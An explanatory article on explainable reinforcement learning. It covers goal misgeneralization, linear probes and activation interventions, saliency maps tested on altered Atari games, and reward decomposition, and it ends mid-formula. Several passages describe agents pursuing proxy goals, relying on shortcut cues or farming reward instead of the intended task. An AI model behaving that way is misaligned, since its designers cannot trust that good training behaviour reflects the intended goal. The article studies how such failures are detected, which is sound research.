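# Explaining What a Reinforcement Learning Agent Is Pursuing

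## What it means for a reinforcement learning agent to pursue something

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. After each action in an environment, such as a video game or a maze, the agent receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Most modern agents are neural networks with millions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from reading those weights why the agents act as they do. The field that studies this problem is called explainable reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers in the field and sorts them by whether they explain an agent's whole rule of behaviour, a stretch of its interaction with the environment, or a single action. The survey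 has no separate category for the agent's goal, yet the goal is often what a person most needs to know, because agents with different goals can behave identically until they meet a new situation.

### Reward, return and policy

At each time step *t*, a reinforcement learning agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a reward *r<sub>t</sub>*. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions. For example, a maze-running policy might take in an image of the maze and output the probabilities of moving up, down, left and right.

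Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, a sum of all the rewards to come in which later ones count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the immediate reward matters, and as γ approaches 1 distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, gives an example. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.99<sup>15</sup> = 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so discounting slightly favours the shorter route.

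The value function gives the return an agent can expect from a state if it follows its policy from there on. A Q-value is the expected return from taking a particular action in a state and following the policy afterwards. If a left turn leads to the reward in 15 steps and a right turn in 17, the Q-values are 0.86 and 0.84. Some training methods learn Q-values and pick the action with the highest one. Actor-critic methods learn both a policy, called the actor, and an estimate of value, called the critic. The critic makes learning less noisy because the training update can compare the reward that followed an action with the critic's estimate, and strengthen the action only when the reward was higher. After training, the actor can usually run without the critic or the reward function.

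### The mouse, the cheese and the corner

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to find a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. The cheese was always in the top-right corner, so the mouse might have learned to go to the cheese or to go to the corner. Both goals lead to the same route and the same reward in every training maze, so a perfect training record is equally good evidence for either.

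If the cheese is moved to a side passage five steps from the start and the corner remains 15 steps away, a cheese-seeking mouse earns 0.99<sup>5</sup> = 0.95. A corner-seeking mouse that never enters the passage earns nothing, although it navigates the maze just as skilfully. The mouse that Langosco and colleagues trained went to the corner.

This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal, one that coincides with the intended goal during training but differs from it elsewhere. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* that this can happen even when the reward was correct throughout training. They distinguish it from capability failures, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random. Competently pursuing the wrong goal can be worse than a capability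 failure. One of their agents, which had learned to follow a guide, kept following a misleading one and accumulated negative reward, while idling or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

An agent can learn to pursue a proxy goal even when some training levels distinguish it from the true goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. Such levels never provide a training signal against the proxy. Suppose one maze in a thousand separates the cheese from the corner, and returns range from 0 to 1. A mouse that always heads for the corner then loses at most 0.001 of its average return. Real training stops short of the optimum, so it may leave a shortfall that small uncorrected. Abdel Sadek and colleagues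 prove a general version of this possibility, but their theorem does not determine which near-optimal policy a given training run will find.

Which goal the agent learns depends on what is easy to learn with the given network and training algorithm, and partly on chance, such as the network's random starting weights. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy relies on simpler features or brings reward more often. A fixed corner may well be simpler for a network to learn than a small object that could be anywhere.

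### Three things that go by the name of "goal"

When someone asks what the mouse's goal is, they may have any of three things in mind.

The training reward is the function the agent was trained to maximise, here a payment for reaching cheese. A person wrote it down, so it is the easiest to inspect. (Whether it captures what that person really wanted is a separate question, that of reward misspecification.)

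The behavioural objective is the reward function that the agent's behaviour appears to maximise, including in situations it was not trained on. For the trained mouse, it is reaching the corner. The concept describes behaviour, and Shah and colleagues say their version does not require an internal representation of a goal or a "desire" to pursue it. They also note that several goals may be consistent with the same behaviour in a given setting. For example, "reach the corner" and "get as far up and to the right as the walls allow" would fit many of the same runs.

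Any behaviour fits some reward function, so this definition may attribute goals too readily. Langosco and colleagues address this by weighing whether an agent's path comes from something optimising a reward or from a "device", a fixed rule with no aim. In a small grid, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading efficiently to the wrong square was goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a path that went astray once the starting point moved. The method gives the phrase "appears to maximise" some content, but it needs a prior over possible objectives, and they concede that the computation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

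Third, the network may contain a pattern of activations that represents a target and that the rest of the network uses to choose moves. Activations are the numbers that pass between the network's layers as it runs. This is a claim about mechanism, so if the mouse's network represents the corner this way, changing that representation should send the mouse somewhere else.

The training reward can differ from the other two because it changes the weights during training, but the finished policy does not normally use it. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* says that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". It also predicts that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. One can doubt that prediction and still accept that training leaves behind whatever the updates happened to strengthen.

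The behavioural objective can also differ from what the network represents internally. A mouse could reach the corner without representing any target, by preferring moves up and to the right and backing out of dead ends. Or the network could represent both the cheese and the corner, and both could influence the next move, so that the mouse takes the cheese when close and ignores it when far. No simple reward function would describe that mouse well, though its inner workings might be quite orderly.

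### Perception and pursuit

Perceiving something is different from pursuing it. The cheese is visible in the image, so the network's activations very likely contain some information about its position, even when the mouse walks straight past it. The mouse must detect the cheese in order to seek it, but detecting it is far from sufficient.

Showing that the cheese affects what the mouse does is also not enough to show that the mouse is pursuing it. A mouse that fled from cheese would be as sensitive to the cheese's position as one that sought it. The walls affect nearly every move, but they are not the goal. This is one reason for caution about saliency maps, which are heatmaps of how strongly each part of the input affects the network's output. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) reports that saliency maps are viewed as insufficient for explaining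 reinforcement learning.

### Probes and interventions

Researchers commonly look for information inside a network with a linear probe, a small linear model trained to predict a chosen quantity from the network's activations. For the mouse, they would run the trained policy on a few thousand mazes, record the activations *h* at some layer, and label each record with the position of the cheese. They would then keep the policy frozen and fit weights *W* and an offset *b* so that *Wh + b* is as close as possible to the label. If the probe then locates the cheese in mazes that weren't used for fitting, the layer contains the cheese's position in a form that a linear model can extract.

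A probe's success doesn't show that the policy uses the information the probe recovers. The supplement to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example, a network that takes three numbers and outputs their sum. The first of its three hidden units holds the sum of the first two inputs, the second holds the sum of all three, and the third holds the third input alone. The output copies the second unit and gives the others zero weight. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit will recover the sum of the first two inputs without error, but the output would still be 9 if that unit were set to 100.

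There are more ways to go wrong with large networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that a probe may detect something merely correlated with the property it is meant to detect. For example, the cheese is in the corner in the mouse's training mazes, so a "cheese probe" fitted on those mazes could be detecting the corner instead. The probe has to be fitted and tested on mazes where the cheese is away from the corner.

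A flexible enough probe can also learn the answers by itself. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on randomly shuffled labels and see how much better it does on the real ones. Even then, accuracy can be an insensitive measure. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a case in which a probe scored 97.5 on the real task and 91.9 on the random one. The length of code needed to transmit the labels, which also reflects how hard they are to extract, differed much more, at 85 kilobits for the real task and 470 for the random one. Another limitation is that the researcher must name the property in advance, as Belinkov (2021) observes in *Probing Classifiers*. If the mouse is pursuing some third thing, probes for cheese and corner will not reveal it.

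To find out what a network uses, one has to interfere with it. An activation intervention changes the network's internal activations while it runs, to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes the variety that builds on probes: use the probe to remove or alter a property in the representation, then measure the effect on the model's predictions. If *w* is the direction in activation space that a probe has found, removal subtracts the part of *h* that lies along it:

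$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

Activation patching replaces information in a network instead of deleting it. A researcher records the activations of the mouse's network in a maze with the cheese on the left, then runs the network in a maze with the cheese on the right and overwrites the part of the activations that the probe reads with the recorded values. If the mouse turns left, the network was using the information that the probe reads.

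Studies of language models show that a model may or may not rely on the information a probe detects in its activations. Belinkov describes a study by Giulianelli and colleagues in which adjusting activations with the help of a probe made a model better at matching verbs to their subjects. In another study, Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties that probes had detected with high accuracy, and the model's performance did not necessarily fall by much.

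Interventions also have weaknesses. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged behaviour after removing information does not prove that the network wasn't using it, because the network may hold a second copy or reach the same result another way. Removal can also be incomplete, or it can damage neighbouring information, in which case we learn little if the mouse then blunders about. A useful control is to delete the same number of randomly chosen directions. Predicting how the behaviour will change is better still. The prediction should be specific, because almost any damage could make the mouse behave differently. For example, we might predict that the mouse will walk to the square we wrote into the network and still find its way round the walls. Confirming this would also help distinguish a represented goal from the many other things a network must use to get through a maze.

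### When to believe a method

One test of a method that claims to expose an agent's goal is whether it recovers a goal that researchers already know by other means. For a mouse agent in a maze, they can establish the goal by varying the cheese's location during training until going to the corner is no longer a good way to get reward, or by watching the agent in so many varied mazes that its behavioural objective is no longer in serious doubt. The method should then give "cheese" for a cheese-seeking mouse and "corner" for a corner-seeking one. If it gives "cheese" for both, it has recovered the training reward, which researchers already knew.

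The second test is whether the method predicts behaviour where candidate goals conflict. The forecasts must be made before the run, for what Abdel Sadek and colleagues call distinguishing levels, in which a policy can serve the proxy goal at the expense of the true one. Correct forecasts in mazes with the cheese in the corner are no evidence for the method, however many there are, because the agent would behave the same way whether it was pursuing the cheese or the corner. Even ten correct forecasts with the cheese elsewhere would be substantial evidence, at least for mazes of that kind.

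## Saliency maps and the Atari tests of them

Most work on saliency maps in reinforcement learning uses Atari 2600 games such as Pong and Breakout, in which the agent sees the same screen as a human player. The map is laid over the screen and is brightest where the input matters most to the network's output. Someone who sees a bright patch on the ball in Pong might conclude that the agent is trying to hit the ball. Several studies have tested such conclusions by altering the games and found that some of the most natural ones were wrong.

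### Computing a map

Jacobian saliency uses derivatives. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network with one output for the value *V* of a state and others for the advantage *A* of each action, which is its Q-value minus *V*. To map the value output, they ran the current frames *s* through the network, calculated the derivative of *V* with respect to every pixel, and took absolute values:

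$$\left|\nabla_s \hat V(s;\theta)\right|$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights. Replacing *V* with the advantage of the chosen action gives the advantage map. In the racing game Enduro, the value map was bright at the horizon, where new cars appear, and on the displayed score. The advantage map was bright only when a car was immediately ahead and the choice of action mattered.

A derivative describes the effect of a minute change to a pixel, and the combination of changes that moves the output most need not look like anything in the game. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, measured the effect of blurring a small region instead. For a frame *I<sub>t</sub>* and a pixel (*i, j*), their method, perturbation saliency, begins by making an altered frame:

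$$I'_t = I_t \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + B(I_t) \odot M_{ij}$$

*B(I<sub>t</sub>)* is a blurred copy of the whole frame, *M<sub>ij</sub>* is a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen pixel and fades towards 0 around it, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The result is the original frame with a smudge at (*i, j*). The next step is to run the network on both versions and compare its logits π<sub>u</sub>, the scores for each action that the network converts into probabilities:

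$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t})\right\rVert^2$$

The smudge is applied only to the latest frame. Repeating the calculation at every fifth pixel across and down gives the map, and doing the same with the critic's value estimate gives a second map. If a smudge on the ball raises or lowers the logit for "up" by 1 and leaves the other logits unchanged, the ball scores 0.5 in either case, so the map does not show the direction of the effect.

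Object saliency gives each whole object on the screen a score. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) found the ghosts, pellets and other objects in Ms. Pac-Man by sliding small template pictures across the screen. They then painted over one object at a time with the background colour and subtracted the new Q-value of the chosen action from the old one. They interpret an object as "good" if its score is positive, meaning that the estimated return falls when the object disappears, and as "bad" if its score is negative.

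Attention maps come from a part of the agent itself. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built agents in which all visual information has to pass through a bottleneck:

1. A vision network turns the screen into a grid of cells, each with a "key" and a "value", which are lists of numbers that include a code for the cell's position.
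2. A second network, which has a memory of earlier steps, produces four queries.
3. The agent multiplies each query with every key and converts the results into weights that sum to 1 across the grid. These weights are the attention map.
4. It adds up the values in proportion to their weights and chooses an action from the four resulting summaries.

A cell with a weight near zero can contribute almost nothing to the action. Mott and colleagues checked this in four games by deleting weights below a tenth of the largest, and the agents played about as well as before. A cell with a high weight is harder to interpret because the vision network mixes in information from neighbouring pixels and earlier frames before the attention step.

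### SARFA and the chosen action

Blurring or masking can alter the output for reasons unrelated to the action the researcher wants to explain. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a chess position in which the program Stockfish traps two enemy pieces with a bishop move. Removing White's queen makes every move look worse, so older methods highlight the queen although it plays no part in the trap. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive. That changes the overall policy, so perturbation saliency highlights the pawn as well.

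Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), scores each feature in two ways. The specificity score is the drop in the chosen action's share of a softmax, a formula that turns Q-values into proportions. For a chosen action â, original state *s* and altered state *s′*:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

The relevance score checks whether the alteration has also reshuffled the remaining actions. Puri and colleagues take a softmax over those actions alone, before and after, and calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D<sub>KL</sub>* between the two, a measure of difference that is zero when they are identical. They convert it into a similarity *K* and combine the scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low:

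$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

For example, a mouse in a maze goes up if its Q-values are 2 for up, 1 for left and 1 for right.

| Effect of hiding a feature | New Q-values (up, left, right) | Drop in Q for up | Δp | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything looks worse | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only up looks worse | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.59 |
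| Left looks better | 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

SARFA correctly gives a low score to the feature in the top row, which object saliency would score as 1. This is an improvement because Q-values often differ far more between states than between actions. In Seaquest, Wang and colleagues found an average state value of about 15 and an average gap of only 0.04 between the best two actions. SARFA does less well in the bottom row, where the feature scores nearly as high as the one that matters even though it has no effect on the value of going up. The relevance score is meant to suppress such features. The penalty can be larger in chess, where there are many more alternative moves. The scores also depend on the scale of the Q-values, so multiplying every Q-value by ten would change the map without changing the agent's choice.

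To evaluate SARFA, Puri and colleagues asked three strong players to mark the important pieces in each of 100 chess puzzles. SARFA's maps matched these marks better than those of older methods, and in a separate study its maps helped people solve puzzles. This is good evidence that the maps make sense to chess players, but weaker evidence about how the program chose its move, because the experts marked what mattered in the position without knowing what the program had relied on.

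### From a heatmap to a testable claim

Greydanus and colleagues used their maps to interpret a Pong agent that won over 95% of its games, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. From watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. They changed their minds after seeing the maps, in which the agent's own paddle was bright and the ball was dark as the ball approached. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that worked because the game was deterministic.

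That may be right, but the map is also compatible with other explanations. The method blurs only the latest frame, and the agent had a memory, so the agent could have been using the ball's position in earlier frames.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how often researchers test such interpretations. They searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that were based on saliency maps, spread across 11 of the papers. In all 46, researchers took the bright areas to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only 3 of the claims had further experimental support. In one of these experiments, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they added a pellet beside the route, which the agent did not eat.

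Some of the claims would be hard to test, such as the claim that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues recommend a pattern for turning a saliency reading into a claim that an experiment could refute: concept *X* is salient, so the agent has learned representation *R*, which results in behaviour *B*. For the mouse, this might become "the cheese is salient, so the mouse has learned to locate cheese, which results in its walking to the cheese". We could then test this claim by moving the cheese.

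### Editing the game instead of the picture

An Atari game draws each screen from a state held in memory, which in Breakout includes the ball's position, the remaining bricks and the score. Saliency methods generally edit the picture after the game has drawn it, so they can produce images that the game never could, such as a smudged ball or a screen without a paddle. The agent received no feedback on such images in training, so a large change in its output when the ball is smudged might be a reaction to a strange image and have little to do with the ball's usual role.

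Atrey and colleagues instead changed the game's state and had the game render the resulting image. They used ToyBox, a set of reimplemented Atari games in which a researcher can set the position of each object. Such changes can still mislead if they alter too much at once. Teleporting the player's character, for example, also changes its distance from every enemy. The best changes preserve the concept being tested, just as a mirrored Breakout wall still contains a tunnel. Atrey and colleagues trained agents with A2C, a standard actor-critic method, and calculated Jacobian, perturbation and object saliency for three cases.

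A well-known strategy in Breakout is to knock a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball can bounce around behind it. The tunnel was bright on the saliency maps, which suggested that the agent had learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them. If so, the tunnel should stay bright wherever it is. But when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks, the tunnel became less salient after a shift to the left and more salient after a shift to the right. Mirroring the bricks also changed the pattern, even when they mirrored the ball and paddle too. The brightness depended heavily on location, which is evidence against the agent having a general concept of a tunnel. The test measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball, so it doesn't show whether the agent was aiming at the tunnel in its usual place.

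In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues hypothesised that the agent was using the score as a guide to its route. They altered the display in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and starting it at 3,000 and counting down. The agent's reward suffered to varying degrees, typically because it died early, while the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in object saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274 across the four alterations. (The paper's text calls these correlations insignificant for all but one alteration, but by the p-values in its appendix, three of the four are significant. They are weak in any case.)

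The map indicated that the score mattered to the agent, and changing the score did disrupt its play. But the map looked much the same whether the agent was playing well or badly, so it could not show how the agent used the score. Some of the disruption may also have come from unfamiliarity, since a score that counts down from 3,000, like a smudged ball, does not occur in normal play.

In the third case, enemies in Amidar seemed to become brighter on the saliency maps as they approached the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, Atrey and colleagues found no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance and its object saliency. Perturbation saliency correlated weakly with distance in the expected direction for all five enemies, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions,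 the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13. Something other than distance had probably produced the original pattern, such as where enemies tend to be at certain points in the game.

These experiments show that a plausible reading of a saliency map can fail under all three types of map. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploration, not explanation. The experiments cover two games and one training method, so they do not show how often such readings fail.

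### The opponent's paddle in Pong

A later finding in Pong shows how misleading a sensible-looking map can be. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents whose decisions a person can follow. Each agent receives a list of the objects on the screen, calculates relations such as the distance between two objects, and chooses an action with a decision tree. When they read their Pong agent's tree, they found that the agent largely ignored the ball and positioned its paddle according to the height of the opponent's paddle.

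The shortcut works because the game moves the opponent's paddle up and down after the ball with a small delay, so the correlation between the heights of the paddle and the ball is above 99%. Delfosse and colleagues tested whether ordinary deep networks depended on the same cue by making the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The networks' scores fell to the level of random play. Yet saliency maps for such agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which are the objects one would hope an agent used.

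The game remained playable without a visible opponent. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the inputs of their decision-tree agents and retrained them, those agents did well in both versions. Without this control, the collapse might only mean that the altered game was too hard.

The maps failed here because saliency measures whether changing an object affects the output, and changing either the ball or the opponent's paddle may have affected it. In the ordinary game, the two almost always indicate the same move. Saliency does not show which one the agent will follow when they indicate different moves, or whether it can play with only one.

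Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended the approach to many more games. Their software, HackAtari, alters a game by overwriting the console's memory during play. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. In a version of Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, all the cars are stationary. Most of the variations are meant to make the game easier, so that a lower score cannot simply be due to greater difficulty.

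The researchers tested agents from several training methods on 17 games, and agents from every method scored markedly worse on the variations overall. IMPALA, one of the most robust methods, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games that the researchers also gave to people. About 130 people practised an original game and then tried its variation. They scored higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games and noticeably lower in only one, a version of Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze.

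Delfosse and colleagues first noticed the Pong shortcut by reading a decision tree. They then altered the game to confirm it and to show that it also affected networks that nobody could read. Blüml and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they argue that altering the environment is the only way to expose an agent's reliance on shortcuts explicitly.

It is less clear that the Pong agents had the wrong goal. *HackAtari* (2024), which introduced the software with 50 variations on 16 games, equates shortcut learning with goal misgeneralization. But an agent that plays at random level has lost its skills, so this looks more like a capability failure. The agent may still have been trying to return the ball, using a cue that had disappeared. A lower score is consistent with either explanation, but the agent's movements in the version with the motionless opponent could help to distinguish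 them. An agent whose goal was to line up with the other paddle would do so skilfully while the ball went past, whereas one that had lost its only guide to the ball might move aimlessly.

### Using maps to suggest experiments

Saliency maps have also revealed problems that watching an agent play did not. Greydanus and colleagues added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded the move an expert agent would make. They trained some agents to imitate the expert with these hints, and others with random pixels in the same place. Both groups scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps showed the difference clearly, because the hint pixels were bright for the agents that copied the hints. When 31 students watched videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, 48% thought the copying agent had the more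 robust strategy, compared with 26% when saliency maps were added.

The maps passed this test, which had a known answer. But the test favoured them, because nobody expects a good player to look at a row of dots above the game. In Pong, the misleading cue was an object that a sensible player would watch anyway.

Maps can also lead a researcher to inspect the right thing. Greydanus and colleagues noticed that the maps of a weak Ms. Pac-Man agent did not highlight the ghosts. They then checked the reward and found that the agent received zero, rather than a penalty, when a ghost caught it. A natural next step would be to add a penalty and see whether the agent starts avoiding ghosts. Mott and colleagues tested their attention maps by pasting an extra fish into the picture in Seaquest, at a time and place where fish never appeared in training. The agent's attention moved to the fish, and it approached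 and fired. The fish existed only in the picture, so it did not disappear, and the agent turned back and fired again. This behaviour is better evidence of pursuit than a bright patch on a map.

Other work has tried to make the maps more dependable. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five perturbation methods on four games. They tested whether each map depended on what the network had learned, and whether degrading the parts of the input the map marked as important affected the agent's decisions. They found that the best method depends on the situation. They also point out that a Q-value combines the value of the state with the value of the action, so a map of it can be ambiguous even when it is accurate.

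The most thorough recent defence is *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025). They add up the saliency within each object, average it over a fixed set of 50 inputs, and track these averages throughout training, rather than interpreting a few striking frames. Because the inputs stay the same, any change in the averages must come from the network's weights. They compare agents under controlled conditions, repeat the main results with other saliency methods, and test the agents' behaviour, for instance by recolouring the bricks in Breakout. They found differences between training algorithms, and agents that relied too heavily on redundant senses.

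They accept that their saliency totals alone cannot establish whether the policy uses a feature, so they include the behavioural tests. In an experiment closer to the question of goals, they trained Pong agents on different reward functions and found that the reward affected both the saliency totals and the agents' strategies. But they knew each reward in advance, and inferring an unknown goal from saliency totals would be much harder.

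### Why a faithful map leaves the goal open

Even if a map had none of these faults and marked exactly the parts of the screen that determined the next action, it would be a poor guide to what the mouse in the maze was pursuing.

If the mouse is in a passage with only one way forward, hiding the cheese will not change its move, so the cheese will be dark on the map even if the mouse is seeking it. If the mouse is seeking the top-right corner, there may be nothing to highlight, because the corner is in the same place in every maze and the network can store that fact in its weights. The map would then show little but the nearby walls. Even the sign in object saliency describes only estimated value, and we cannot infer where the agent will end up from the action with the highest value in one state.

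Even thousands of saliency maps would leave the agent's goal unclear. They would show which objects often influence its moves, but obstacles, enemies and the agent's own position will rank high whatever its goal is. In Seaquest, an agent that shoots fish for points and one that shoots them only to clear a path to a diver could produce the same map when firing.

In the Atari game Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to the top of the screen and rescue her joey while monkeys attack her. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, which brings in more reward than the rescue. A saliency map that highlights a monkey would be accurate for such an agent, but also for one fighting its way to the joey. HackAtari includes a version of Kangaroo without dangerous monkeys or falling coconuts. In that version, an agent trying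 to reach the joey would have a clear path to climb, while one trying to punch monkeys would have no reason to leave the bottom floor.

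## Splitting a value estimate by reward type, time and future state

In Kangaroo, the Q-value of punching a monkey estimates all the reward to come, so part of it should come from monkeys and part from the joey. An ordinary agent learns only the total. If the designer also trains the agent to learn the parts, a researcher can split the total by reward type, by when the reward arrives, or by the states in which the agent collects it.

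### Splitting by reward type

Many control tasks specify the desired behaviour through a composite reward, as *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, with components such as task progress, control cost and smoothness. Suppose that the reward at each step is a sum of rewards of different types *c*. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the Q-value splits in the same way:

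$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_c Q^\pi_c(s,a)$$

Here *Q<sub>c</sub>* is the Q-value calculated from rewards of type *c* alone, and π is the agent's policy. The equation is exact for any fixed policy. Each type of reward may be a complicated function of the state, but the total reward must be a sum or weighted sum of the types. If a reward multiplied speed by safety, this equation would not give speed and safety separate values.

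For example, suppose an agent in a platform game can jump or wait, and its rewards come from coins, enemies and a time penalty.

| | Coin | Enemy | Time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | +6 | −3 | −1 | +2 |
| Wait | +2 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Difference | +4 | −3 | 0 | +1 |

The agent jumps because 2 is more than 1, but those totals alone don't show that it is risking the enemy to get the coin. The differences also show that the time penalty doesn't affect the choice, because it is the same either way.

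Researchers first used such splits to build agents, and only later to explain them. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built an agent from subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process. A central arbitrator adds up their Q-values for each action and picks the action with the highest sum. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) gave one network a separate output, or head, for each part of the reward to speed up learning. Their agent played Ms. Pac-Man at above-human level. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) used the split to explain an agent's choices, and found that some of the earlier training methods produced parts that were misleading as explanations.

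### Which future the parts describe

To update a Q-value, a learning algorithm needs an assumption about what the agent will do next. In the hybrid architecture, each head uses the next action that is best for its own type of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead find the action that is best for the total and use it for every type:

$$a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\left[r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^+)\right]$$

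Here *s′* is the next state, *r<sub>c</sub>* is the reward of type *c* that the agent has just received, and α is the learning rate. The difference between the two kinds of update matters a great deal for explanation, although *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021), which compares them, describes it as slight.

Juozapaitis and colleagues demonstrated this in CliffWorld, a small grid with cliffs, gold and a treasure that ends the episode. In the cell directly below the treasure, the hybrid agent kept moving right into a wall until time ran out. Its treasure head assigned almost full value to moving right, because the agent could still go up on the next step. Its gold head added the value of going to get the gold.

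In a rough example of this error, the treasure is worth 15 and the gold 10, with a discount factor of 0.99. Going up earns 15 and ends the episode. Going right delays the treasure by a step, which reduces its value to 14.85, and if the gold were ten moves away it would add 10 × 0.99<sup>10</sup> = 9.04. The total of 23.89 exceeds 15, but the agent can't earn both rewards, because it would have to go up next to get the treasure and walk away to get the gold.

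CliffWorld is small enough to calculate the true value of each reward type under the agent's current policy. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that their method came to match these values almost exactly, while the hybrid architecture's errors remained large. They also proved that their update converges to the optimal policy and to the correct value for each type when the agent stores its values in a table. The proof requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, with a suitably shrinking learning rate, and does not cover neural networks.

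van Seijen and colleagues were aware that the sum of their heads is generally not consistent with the optimal policy. They accepted this in exchange for values that are easier to learn. In one experiment, an agent collected five fruits from ten possible locations on a grid, with one head per location. The best version learned the values of a policy that moves at random, and then chose the action with the highest total. The parts of a random policy's value do add up exactly. But a chart of them would show which fruits the agent would find by wandering about, and we want to know which fruit it is heading for.

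A milder form of this problem affects Sarsa, an algorithm that updates each value using the action the agent takes next. Russell and Zimdars showed that their subagents reach a globally optimal policy with Sarsa, but a suboptimal one if each learns independently by Q-learning. Juozapaitis and colleagues object that Sarsa's values describe the agent while it is still exploring. The value of a path along a cliff edge would include a penalty for falling because the agent sometimes stepped off at random during training, even if the trained agent never does.

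### Minimal sufficient explanations

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the list of differences between two actions a reward difference explanation, and draw it as a bar chart with one bar per reward type. The chart becomes hard to read when there are many types, as with an agent that played the video game Dota 2, whose reward function had more than ten. They therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the bars needed to explain the choice.

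Let Δ<sub>c</sub> be the difference for type *c* between the preferred action and the alternative. The first step is to add up everything that counts against the preferred action:

$$d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0} |\Delta_c|$$

The positive half of the explanation, MSX<sup>+</sup>, is the smallest set of positive differences whose sum is greater than *d*. For the jump, *d* is 3 and the coin contributes 4, so the coin alone outweighs the enemy.

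The negative half, MSX<sup>−</sup>, shows why the agent needed every reason in the positive half. To find it, add up the positive half without its smallest member:

$$v = \sum_{c\in \text{MSX}^+} \Delta_c - \min_{c\in \text{MSX}^+} \Delta_c$$

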